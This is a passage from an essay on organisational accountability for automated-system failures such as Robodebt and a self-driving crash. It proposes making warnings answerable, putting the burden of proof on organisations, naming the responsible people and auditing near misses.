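In most of these cases, someone had given a warning beforehand. Taylor and Palmen understood what was wrong and told their superiors, who were free to ignore them. Robodebt continued for nearly five years after the first legal advice. An organisation can make warnings harder to ignore by requiring a named manager to answer serious ones in writing by a fixed date, and by sending any that go unanswered to internal audit.

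The people harmed often had to prove the case themselves. Australians had to find old payslips, and the Florida plaintiffs had to hire someone to extract data from a wrecked car's computer. Most people can't do this, so organisations hear about only a fraction of their mistakes. When an automated system makes a decision against someone, the organisation should have to show that the decision was right.

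Companies also tend to explain the technical cause of a failure without saying which people were involved. xAI, for example, described a code update, and OpenAI described a security vulnerability. An inspector given such an explanation should ask who approved the change, who saw the first sign of trouble, and what that person did next.

People were seldom punished in proportion to their power to prevent the harm. Vasquez has a criminal record, but the executives who set the terms of her job do not. The Australian officials who had already left the public service avoided its penalties. Laws could let regulators pursue managers after they leave, as British banking rules do.

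An auditor can look for these weaknesses before anyone dies by picking a recent near miss, such as a wrong score that a nurse caught in time, and asking the organisation to complete the table of dates, knowledge and powers within a week. If the organisation can't fill in the "who knew" column for an incident that embarrassed nobody, it is unlikely to manage it after a death, when the people involved may have lawyers.
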